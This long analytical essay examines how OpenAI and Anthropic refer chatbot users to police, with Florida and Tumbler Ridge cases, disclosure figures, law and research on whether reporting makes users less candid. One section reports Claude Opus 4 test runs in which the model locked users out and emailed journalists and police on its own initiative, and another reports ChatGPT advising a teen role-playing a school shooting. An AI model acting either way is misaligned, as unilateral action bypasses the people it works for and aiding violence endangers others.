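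A lawyer both counsels her client and decides whether to report him. At OpenAI, ChatGPT talks to the user, and staff who read what he wrote decide whether to tell the police. The company's account of this process doesn't mention staff trying to dissuade him, so any attempt to do that has to come from ChatGPT, during the conversation.

In October 2026, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, whether or not anyone reports the user. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account if this happens repeatedly.

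Anthropic has published less about its process. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) tells users that its Safeguards Team monitors how they use its products, and that the company may warn them or limit, suspend or end their access. Its privacy policy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, allows disclosure to law enforcement when Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property." Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that these policies explain what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold.

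The difference in wording could matter to the builder if he had discussed his false invoices with an assistant instead of a lawyer. OpenAI's standard for referring users to the police appears in a statement about violence, so the company probably would not refer him. It might still close his account, because it also prohibits illicit activity. The word "property" in Anthropic's wording could be read to include the bank's money. But the Anthropic referrals reported in the press all concern threats of violence, so the broader wording may make no difference in practice.

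### Alerts, child abuse reports and legal demands

A referral is one of several ways information about a ChatGPT user can leave OpenAI. The table gives the company's latest figures. The first is from an OpenAI post of October 30, 2026, as described in Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The others are from OpenAI's statistics page, *Trust & transparency*.

| What leaves the company | Who receives it | Latest volume |
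|---|---|---|
| Referral about possible violence | Police or another authority | Over 200, July–September 2026 |
| Alert about a user's safety | A parent or chosen contact | No figure on either page |
| Report of child abuse material | The national clearing house | 126,597, January–June 2026 |
| Answer to a demand for account details | The agency that asked | 620 requests received, January–June 2026 |
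| Answer to a demand for conversations | The agency that asked | 146 requests received, January–June 2026 |
| Answer to an emergency request | The agency that asked | 28 requests received, January–June 2026 |

Alerts mainly concern teenagers. Parents who link their account to their child's cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026 it has also told them when it deactivates their child's account over violence. In April it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when they might need support. Alerts and referrals are not entirely separate, because OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it might involve the police in rare cases when a teenager is in acute distress.

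It is unclear how reliably the alerts work. Researchers from an institute run by Common Sense Media, an American watchdog for children's media, posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The accounts registered to their supposed parents received only a handful of alerts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active. If that explains the result, a family can set up the controls and still go without working alerts for a while. During that time, a teenager who has heard of the alerts might hold back even though his parents would not have received one.

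US law requires online providers that discover apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. OpenAI made roughly 300 of these reports for every police referral, if it kept reporting at the same rate into the third quarter. It counted 126,226 pieces of reported content, or about one per report, so these figures mostly reflect files and requests that broke the rules. They are little help in estimating how often users admit to having abused a child, as the men in the Maryland study did.

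In November 2026 OpenAI added a step that comes closer to steering users away from harm. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports that when the company flags an attempt to get or create child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT will remove the conversation, block the user for 24 hours, explain the harm, and direct them to specialist services that help people change their behavior. OpenAI may report repeat offenders to the police. This resembles a lawyer's approach in that advice comes before any report to the police, but the company must still report the material itself.

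Authorities can also approach the company with legal demands. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 separates "non-content requests," such as subpoenas for a user's name or payment details, from "content requests," such as search warrants for what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered. OpenAI received 75 content requests and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It also received ten emergency requests and granted one. In the first half of 2026, content requests nearly doubled, and non-content and emergency requests almost tripled. These figures exclude American national security orders, which the government lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range was 0 to 249. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic received no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025, and its count leaves out the referrals it makes on its own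 initiative.

For the candor argument, the important difference between a search warrant and a referral is how the police come to suspect the user. An investigator who obtains a warrant usually suspects the user already, and would even if the user had never opened ChatGPT. With a referral, the police may learn of the user only because he confided in the assistant. A rational person with a harmful plan would therefore have more reason to fear 200 referrals than several hundred subpoenas.

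### Tumbler Ridge and the rise in referrals

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. According to Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, several reviewers wanted the company to alert local officials. Its leaders decided against this and deactivated the account instead. The user opened a second account and carried on. In February 2026 the user killed two family members at home and then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacks wounded more than two dozen others.

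OpenAI deactivated the user's account without telling anyone who could have intervened. A lawyer who keeps a client's secret can raise the matter again at their next meeting, but deactivating the account ended a conversation that might have helped. It also failed to keep the user off ChatGPT.

It is harder to say what a report would have achieved. The campus police released Poddar despite his psychologist's report. Officers in British Columbia would have had some disturbing writing from eight months before the attack, and nobody can know how they would have interpreted it. The case is better evidence that reviewers can recognize a dangerous user than that a report would have prevented the attack. Even the conclusion about reviewers is tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people who never hurt anyone had accounts that alarmed reviewers just as much.

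In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff from several departments met to discuss about ten cases and decide when the company should go to the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Mint, an Indian newspaper. One case involved a Texas teenager who had been using ChatGPT to role-play a shooting at his school. He uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun, and ChatGPT reportedly played along for hours and advised him on where to enter. OpenAI did not report him, and its employees knew of no violence he had committed since. It had, however, reported a Tennessee high-school student who seemed to be planning a school shooting.

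The investigators at the meeting wanted OpenAI to refer many more people than the 15 to 30 it was reportedly referring each year. The company's lawyers argued for more privacy, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly had. OpenAI defended its restraint by saying that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. The company was right to consider this harm from mistaken reports, but it appears to have given less weight to the harm of staying silent.

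Altman apologized to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. The victims' families filed seven lawsuits, and British Columbia later sued too. OpenAI says it would refer the same account to the police if it appeared today.

The number of referrals has since risen steeply. At 15 to 30 a year, OpenAI would have averaged about four to eight a quarter. It says it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 27 to 53 times as many. The true increase could be quite different, because the lower figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper and the higher one from the company, and they may not have counted the same things. Still, differences in counting are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by place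 or outcome.

An ordinary user's risk of being reported remains tiny. If ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users, 200 referrals in three months would be one for every four million of them. The risk is obviously much higher for someone who describes a plan to kill, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many people do that. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the model's r, the share of undissuaded users whom a report stops, from the totals.

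OpenAI claims that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." Rijo found that it supported this claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Brazil. According to the authorities, the farmer had talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. Police arrested him, and after 54 days in custody he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. The report may well have saved the boy's life, but two cases are not enough to tell how often the other 200 or so referrals prevented anything. OpenAI has promised a regular report on community safety with "relevant data," starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the outcomes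 of referrals.

### The two Florida cases

A referral from OpenAI led to the arrest of a 25-year-old man in Florida in May 2026. According to *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account based on reporting by USA Today, he began confiding in ChatGPT in March, after his girlfriend of six months had left him. At first he wrote about her hobbies, his jealousy and his hope of getting her back. His messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide, and he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean report, adds that he planned to wait for her in the parking lot of a sports facility and claimed to have bought several guns. His lawyer later said he owned none.

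OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages. Deputies then visited the woman, who had screenshots of many harassing and threatening messages he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. The court sentenced him to eight years' probation and withheld a formal finding of guilt, which spared him a felony conviction.

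This is probably the best published example of a referral that worked. The woman already had evidence, but she had been so afraid of his reaction that she ended the relationship by phone. The referral led the police to contact her. The case also shows how slow the process can be. If he made the end-of-month threat in March, as the Korean report suggests, his deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office saw the threat.

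The sheriff's office received only the man's side of the conversation. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains of the same omission. Without ChatGPT's replies, the police cannot see whether it tried to calm the user or encouraged him, as it did the Texas teenager, and no one else can use these cases to find out how well it steers people.

The second case involves Anthropic. Early on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The next night she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its human review team contacted the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony.

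The sheriff said the arrested user had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she did not know Anthropic employees could read what she wrote. If so, the reporting rule could not have made her less candid, because the candor argument applies only to users who know they might be reported. The rule could still make users who have since read about her arrest less candid.

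Her case also shows one way that confiding in an assistant can be more dangerous than confiding in a lawyer. Florida's law covers threats that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person." Tom's Hardware suggests that a conversation with Claude may qualify. If the court agrees, typing a threat to Claude would be a crime partly because Anthropic's staff can read the chat. The builder commits no offense by telling his lawyer about the invoices, and a report would expose only his plan, whereas a Florida user who types a threat might be guilty even if he never planned to carry it out.

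Other Anthropic referrals have involved people who said they were joking. In August 2026 a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. According to Brinsa, the man wrote this on a Friday, and the company banned him and notified the police the following Tuesday. By early September nobody had arrested or charged him. In November a man in South Korea, angry at Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. The company told the FBI, which told the Korean police. Officers searched his apartment eight days after the threat. They found no explosives and decided he posed no danger, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026).

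A reviewer cannot search an apartment to find out whether someone is joking, so it would be unfair to call these referrals careless. But both men had threatened Anthropic, which was reading their messages, so the company was the potential victim as well as the adviser. A therapist whose patient threatens her faces the same conflict, though she knows far more about him.

### Reports that a model sends on its own

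In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a technical report on testing, for its model Claude Opus 4. Testers had placed the model in simulated situations where its user was doing something seriously wrong, given it access to a command line, and told it to take initiative or act boldly. It often did so, and in some tests it locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it tried to alert regulators that a drug company was planning to falsify clinical trial safety data.

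Anthropic wrote that earlier models had done similar things, though less readily. It thought such intervention might be appropriate in principle, but warned that a model could intervene wrongly if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. After Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, summarized the finding on social media, many people thought it meant that Claude would report ordinary customers. Bowman deleted his post and explained that the behavior had appeared only in tests, with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

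He was right that the tests don't measure how often this would happen in normal use. Someone typing into a chat window has not given the model a way to email the police. But businesses increasingly give agents access to email and company files, so the test conditions are closer to normal use than they were in 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since told their models not to report wrongdoing on their own initiative. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 describing the character and conduct it wants from Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, though it accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle once other options were exhausted. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not prepared for AI whistleblowers.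 Claude may still object or refuse to help. OpenAI says in the late-2025 versions of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, that they must not act as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

These are instructions to models, and training does not guarantee that a model will follow them. They also do not restrict the companies' staff. If a user asks Claude whether it will report him, it can truthfully answer that it won't, but the police may still visit him because a reviewer read the conversation. To be honest with him, Claude would also have to explain what the company might do, much as a lawyer should explain the exceptions to her duty of confidentiality.

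### What the law protects and permits

American law gives conversations with an AI assistant no general privilege like the one for lawyers and their clients. Bradley Heppner, a defendant charged with fraud, used Claude to work through his possible defenses and later shared the resulting documents with his lawyers. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered these documents. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what he wrote to the authorities.

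One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and a court might rule differently if a client used an assistant on his lawyer's instructions. But under the judge's reasoning about the privacy policy, a company that reserves the right to report a few dangerous users may weaken every user's claim to confidentiality in court, including the claims of people with no harmful plans. The driver who ran a red light would therefore be unwise to ask an assistant whether the pedestrian's carelessness gives him a defense.

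Heppner's case concerned evidence for a court. A different law, the federal Stored Communications Act, governs what a company may volunteer. It generally forbids the service providers it covers from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. As an exception, a provider may disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI (2026) uses nearly the same test in its policy on government requests. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so a company has much the same discretion as a lawyer under the ABA's rule.

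The companies are free to stay silent, but lawsuits could make silence expensive. The Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of negligence and wrongful death, and British Columbia is suing it for failing to warn the police. The *Tarasoff* duty grew out of the same kind of claim. If the new plaintiffs win, a company unsure about a user will risk damages by staying silent, while a mistaken referral will usually cost it very little.

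## Whether AI users hold back when they may be reported

If lawsuits push AI companies to refer more users to the police, the referrals will protect people only as long as dangerous users keep revealing their plans to chatbots. The software that flags conversations, the staff who review them and the assistant that might talk a user out of a plan all depend on what the user chooses to write. People confide in machines quite freely, so they could end up disclosing much less. Researchers have studied how surveillance changes what people look up online and how privacy affects what they tell chatbots, but they do not seem to have tested what people stop telling a chatbot once they know that the company that runs it may call the police.

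### What people tell machines

*It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gale Lucas and colleagues, is the usual reference for the claim that people open up to machines. Volunteers answered health-screening questions from a "virtual human," an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some volunteers that a person controlled the character and others that it was automated. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

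People cite this experiment to show that software makes a good confidant, but it also suggests that users might confide less if they believe a person could be at the other end. A ChatGPT user who learns that staff may read flagged conversations may react more strongly than the volunteers did, because they risked only embarrassment.

Newer work on chatbots has similar but more mixed findings. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. One man thought he could tell ChatGPT more than a person because he would not feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. But a woman who talked to chatbots about her trauma said she would be less open with one that seemed too robotic. Cao and colleagues also cite experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that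 talked about its own feelings.

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and in its February 2026 survey one adult in ten reported using them for emotional support. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults, from June 2026, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 56% among people who called themselves AI enthusiasts. It was 43% among parents with children at home, compared with 25% among users without children at home.

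DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and runs a chat service that competes on privacy, so it benefits if people worry about what they have told other companies' chatbots. It used an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region, and did not weight the results. The 32% is easy to misread because it can include people who have also confided in someone else. A man who tells a chatbot about his debts but hides them from his parents counts toward it, even if he has told his best friend. In one place DuckDuckGo describes such secrets as things users have "never shared with another person," but the survey question, as DuckDuckGo describes it elsewhere, doesn't establish that. Still, even a much lower figure would mean that millions of people tell chatbots things that somebody close to them doesn't know.

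According to Pew Research Center's *Mixed comfort levels sharing personal health information with chatbots*, only 29% of people who use chatbots for health questions were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with them. Another 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not comfortable. All of them already used chatbots for health questions, so discomfort does not stop everyone from asking.

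### Searching and reading after the Snowden disclosures

Some of the best evidence that surveillance changes behavior online comes from 2013. That June, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained data from large internet companies. Many people learned about it at the same time, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after the news.

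In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google Trends, which tracks the popularity of search terms, to compare searches before and after the 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance. They had people rate 282 terms for sensitivity, including how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, searches fell for the terms that raters thought might cause such trouble. These were the main terms affected in the United States, while in other countries searches on personally sensitive subjects also fell. The effect was small, and an early version of the paper put the US drop at about two percentage points.

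Jonathon Penney found a larger drop on Wikipedia in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He used a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security had drawn up for monitoring social media to choose 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, and followed their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then checks for a sudden change in level and a change of slope. Views fell immediately, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on how one calculates the drop. They had been rising before June 2013 and declined afterward, which he took as a sign of a lasting effect.

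Neither study had a comparison group of people who missed the news, so something else may explain part of each result. Google Trends reports a term's share of all searches, which can fall because people search more for other things. People also read more about terrorism when it is in the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, probably sent many readers to the articles Penney was following, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. Penney compared these articles with less sensitive ones that did not show the same drop, but this does not fully answer the objection, because the bombing would have given people no reason to read the less sensitive ones. His evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than his evidence for a sudden one, since more unrelated events can influence the trend as the months pass.

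Both studies found declines concentrated in topics that people might expect a government to care about, although they used different data, so some of the effect was likely real. But reading about car bombs is legal, and hardly any of Wikipedia's readers were planning to build one. The studies therefore mostly show innocent people avoiding a subject because they feared how it would look. Neither study offers much evidence about people with harmful plans, and someone who avoids an encyclopedia article does not miss a conversation in which another person might have talked him out of such a plan.

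*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) uses the Wikipedia drop to illustrate a mathematical model in which self-censorship depends on how much the authorities can see, how much they tolerate and how severely they punish. The 2013 disclosures changed only people's awareness of surveillance. The paper also discusses evidence that personal legal threats and the certainty of government surveillance cause more self-censorship than statutes do. If AI users are similar, news of a stranger's arrest over a chat would lead more of them to censor themselves than a sentence in a privacy policy would, even though the policy applies to all of them.

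### Experiments and interviews with chatbot users

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) describes an experiment that comes close to varying how private a chatbot seems. In it, 127 Americans talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to 63 of them as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and to the other 64 as a companion that would remember what they shared. For the companion group, the second session displayed the first conversation above the new chat. One session was about hobbies and the other was about loneliness, including broken relationships that still caused pain.

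On a seven-point scale, participants felt about half a point more comfortable discussing loneliness with the stranger than with the companion. The gap was about 0.7 points when loneliness was the topic of the first session, and was not significant when it was the topic of the second. One participant who began with books and music said these safe topics made it easier to open up later. People who started this way also enjoyed the second conversation more with the companion than with the stranger, so a chatbot that remembers does not always put people off.

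The evidence on what people disclosed is less clear than the evidence on how comfortable they felt. Participants in both groups rated their own honesty at about 6.5 out of 7, which leaves little room for a difference to show. On the subject of loneliness, those writing to the stranger averaged 86 words and those writing to the companion averaged 73. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 30 more words for the stranger to three fewer. Some who talked to the companion said they held back. One kept answers about personal relationships vague, and another avoided names and anything identifiable.

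Cox and colleagues varied what the chatbot would remember and how familiar it acted. They did not vary whether anyone else might read or report the conversation, and they asked about nothing that would interest the police, so their study concerns general privacy. It also shows how easily users can be wrong about their privacy, because the researchers logged every message, though without reading them, even when the chatbot acted like a stranger and promised to forget.

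Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) came closest to asking about reports in their vignette survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone had shared the user's conversations. The details varied at random, including the recipient (such as a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency) and the purpose (such as advertising, medical assessment or fighting terrorism). Respondents rated on a 100-point scale how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

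Who received the conversations made almost no difference. Compared with a hospital, a government agency raised concern by 0.7 points and lowered appropriateness by 0.2. The margins of error are narrow, so an average difference of much more than three points is unlikely. Giving the purpose as fighting terrorism had no significant effect either. Ratings did depend on whether the company had asked for consent and whether it had removed names and other identifying details. Not telling users about the collection at all lowered appropriateness by about four points.

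The survey can't support the conclusion that users fear the government no more than a hospital, or that news about police referrals would not alarm them much. Giving a government agency a large collection of chats is different from giving a police officer one user's chats because a reviewer thinks that user is dangerous. The scenarios also combined details freely, so an agency might receive anonymous chats in order to personalize advertising. Only about 160 of the 9,000 scenarios would have combined a government agency with fighting terrorism, and Tran and colleagues did not analyze that combination separately. Respondents rated how they felt about data sharing in general and were not asked what they would stop typing.

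The interview studies were not experiments, but they help explain why users might not react to a reporting rule. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). Participants often found chatbots less intimidating than professional care. They also wrongly believed that these conversations had the same legal protection as those with a licensed therapist, citing laws such as HIPAA, the American law on health information privacy. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for the related mistake of treating emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial details or location. Someone who thinks this way might tell a chatbot whom they want to hurt even if they would not give it their card number.

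Almost all participants in the later study by Cao and colleagues, in the summer of 2025, had shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy when they did. A few assumed that a chatbot built to be empathetic would also have stronger privacy protections, although nothing guarantees this. One participant contrasted chatbots with health professionals, who must by law keep information safe, and said that nobody knows who sees what a user types. He mainly worried that companies would use the text to train other models.

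Both studies were small and deliberately recruited people who already used chatbots for support or had felt understood by one, so people who avoided chatbots for fear of exposure were unlikely to take part. The questions were about security and privacy in general, so the interviews cannot show how people would behave if they thought a conversation might lead to a police visit.

### What users have done since companies began reporting

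No published experiment appears to have compared what chatbot users disclose when told that the company may report them with what others disclose when told that it will not. No one seems to have published usage data that would show a change after August 2025, when OpenAI said it might tell the police about users who threatened others, or after the arrests of 2026. Only the companies can check their own records for such a change.

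The public figures don't measure whether users hold back. Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although it worded the question differently in the two years. That rise makes it unlikely that ordinary users left in large numbers after August 2025. But someone can keep asking a chatbot for recipes after he stops telling it about his temper, so the number of users could rise even if the disclosures that matter disappeared.

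A survey by the security company Malwarebytes, *90% of people don't trust AI with their data*, gives the impression that users do hold back. In it, 43% of respondents said they had stopped using ChatGPT, and 88% said they did not freely share personal information with AI tools. Those who stopped using ChatGPT may have had reasons other than privacy, and a company that sells security software is likely to reach people who worry about security. Even if the sample were representative, the 88% would include people who withhold only details such as their address.

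Stated intentions are no more helpful. Half the users in *'AI is from the devil.' Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing* were willing to stop using chatbots for privacy reasons such as a data leak. In a survey published by the broadcaster KEYT, 51% of AI users said that learning that courts could subpoena their chats would make them much more likely to ask a human lawyer instead of ChatGPT. Half of the users surveyed had not known this, so many must have been reacting to something they had just learned. They may not act the same way when they next need advice and a lawyer costs several hundred dollars an hour. The question was also about subpoenas rather than referrals.

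Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 2.5 million posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that users became more sensitive about privacy after security incidents and after new features with questionable effects on privacy. This is good evidence that people notice such events and complain about them, but it does not show whether the people who complained then changed what they typed. People who post about ChatGPT are also not typical of its users.

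Opinion polls about reporting are more relevant, but they measure what people think companies should do about others. In Canada, a month after the Tumbler Ridge killings, the Angus Reid Institute (2026) found that 32% would require AI companies to report "potentially illegal" activity to the authorities. Another 45% would require it only for illegal activity. In April, 77% of subscribers who answered a survey by The Logic (2026), a Canadian business publication, supported mandatory reports of suspected imminent violence, though nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. Americans leaned the other way on a differently worded question. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), 62% thought technology companies had a greater obligation to protect their customers' data than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, while 20% thought the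 reverse.

The countries and samples differ, and the questions also bring different people to mind. A question about imminent violence makes people think of a killer, as Zacharias's kidnapping case probably did, while one about customers' data makes them think of themselves. People may also say less to ChatGPT even if they want companies to report dangerous users, or keep telling it everything even if they oppose all reporting.

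Police arrested people in 2026 over threats they had typed months after OpenAI's statement, so a reporting rule does not silence everyone it targets. These arrests don't show how many others held back. The growing number of referrals doesn't show this either, because the companies changed how readily they report users at the same time.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect than with lawyers

Without a direct test, we can only compare AI users with the clients and patients whom researchers have studied. The most obvious difference that would make the chilling effect small is that AI users are less aware that they may be reported. Only 25% of the adults in DuckDuckGo's survey knew that law enforcement could subpoena AI chats. The survey listed six facts about storage, review and disclosure, including that employees can review chats, and 43% of all respondents and a third of active AI users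 knew none of them. The list did not include referrals to the police, which probably even fewer people know about.

If a quarter of users with harmful plans know about referrals, which is a generous estimate, and the rest feel entirely safe, disclosure among these users could fall by at most 25%, even if everyone who knew stopped talking. For the stubborn group described earlier, whom advisers seldom dissuade and reports often stop, reporting would prevent more harm than confidentiality unless disclosure fell by at least 54%. For the receptive group the threshold is only 12%, but reaching it would require about half of the informed users to stop disclosing their plans.

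This reasoning has two weaknesses. People planning a crime may care more than the average adult about who reads their messages. Users can also feel watched without knowing of any reporting rule. Tran and colleagues' respondents rated the statement that their chats would stay private at 40 out of 100 on average, so they already leaned toward disbelief. If suspicious users already hold back because they assume someone is always reading, announcing a reporting rule may not make them hold back more. It would mainly affect trusting users, like those who thought HIPAA protected them.

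Learning about referrals could shock those users. But even the protection they imagine they have includes an exception for reporting. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that HIPAA allows disclosures to avert a serious and imminent threat to health or safety. A user who understood the rules for therapists, and believed that they covered ChatGPT, would already expect someone to report a plan to kill.

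Habit probably makes the effect smaller too. Tran and colleagues' respondents were worried about the privacy of their ChatGPT conversations, yet 47% had discussed their health with it, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. Tran and colleagues also summarize studies of published chat logs, which, unlike surveys, record what people did. These studies found users sharing health conditions, email addresses and even passport numbers. Users could keep sharing despite their worries after they learn about referrals, although fear of arrest may deter them more than fear of a leaked email address.

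Another difference is that much of what people tell chatbots seems to slip out. Cao and colleagues' participants described letting down their guard and getting caught up in conversation, particularly by voice. The candor argument depends on a client weighing the rule before he speaks, which is plausible for the builder. He has made an appointment, is paying by the hour, and can decide beforehand to leave out the invoices. Someone who types to a chatbot at two in the morning because he is furious may not think about the rule at all, in which case it will neither keep him from talking nor deter him.

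Companies also rarely report users, so a user seldom hears of a case, and even one with a violent plan may think he is unlikely to be reported.

### Reasons to expect a larger effect

A user's messages to an assistant are in writing, so the company can hand over his exact words with the date and time. A client who tells his lawyer something in her office leaves only her memory of it and perhaps a note, and he can dispute both. In the Florida stalking case, federal agents gave the sheriff two months of messages. A user who understands this has reason to be careful about old conversations as well as the next one, because a remark he has forgotten may still be on a server.

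Monitoring also covers far more than a lawyer hears. Clients choose which matters to bring to her, while OpenAI's software scans whatever its users write, including fiction, jokes and diary-like entries. This could silence many people who have no plan to hurt anyone. A novelist who wants help with a murder scene may wonder whether a reviewer will take it for a confession. If she stops asking, she loses that help without making anyone safer, because she had no plan for an assistant to talk her out of.

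She cannot look up what would lead a company to report her. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and found that none of the six companies disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. None required the target of a threat to be identifiable or explained whether it tells users afterward that it has reported them. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks of physical harm to others. That limit appears in its safety notice, but its later privacy policy allows it to share information with governments for broader reasons, including protecting property, and the company does not explain which document takes precedence. Microsoft tells customers that it may report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers, which need not involve violence.

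Disagreements among Cheon and colleagues show how unclear the policies are. Three of the researchers independently judged what each of six companies disclosed on eight points, with the documents side by side and a written guide to reading them. Even after settling how to treat conflicting documents, they disagreed on seven of the 48 judgments. They were unanimous about only four of the companies on how severe a harm must be for a referral. An ordinary user can therefore only guess how serious a threat has to be, and the safest choice is to say nothing about violence.

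The lawyers in Zacharias's survey may have met less of this caution because their clients trusted them as people and assumed they would report only as a last resort. People trust AI companies much less. Only 14% of DuckDuckGo's respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, while 39% did not trust them at all and 48% did not trust the US government at all. Users who distrust both the company and the government it would report them to are more likely to assume the worst about an unclear rule.

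These reasons apply most strongly to users who know about referrals and have something that could be reported, while the reasons for a smaller effect mostly concern other users, so both could be right. Average disclosure might barely change while the few users with serious plans learn to keep them to themselves, as offenders in treatment in Maryland apparently did. A survey of ordinary users would miss this change, just as a survey of ordinary legal clients would miss a similar one.

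### Switching to models that nobody monitors

A client who fears his lawyer will report him gains nothing by changing lawyers, because every lawyer in his state works under the same rule, but a chatbot user can switch to a more private option. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and no company can read the conversations of a person who runs one on his own computer. Tran and colleagues note that organizations in medicine and journalism already use such models to protect patients and clients. People who lack the equipment or skill to run a model themselves can use an intermediary such as DuckDuckGo, which offers free, anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

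Nobody seems to have counted how many users switch assistants because they fear a report. One survey result suggests that people do not sort their conversations very carefully between private and monitored assistants. *'AI is from the devil'* found that "partially local" users, who run some of their chatbots on their own machines, shared more data with online services than other users did. They also used those services more often and for more purposes, so they may simply be enthusiasts. The survey asked about ordinary personal data, though, and someone planning to hurt a colleague has a stronger reason to choose an assistant carefully.

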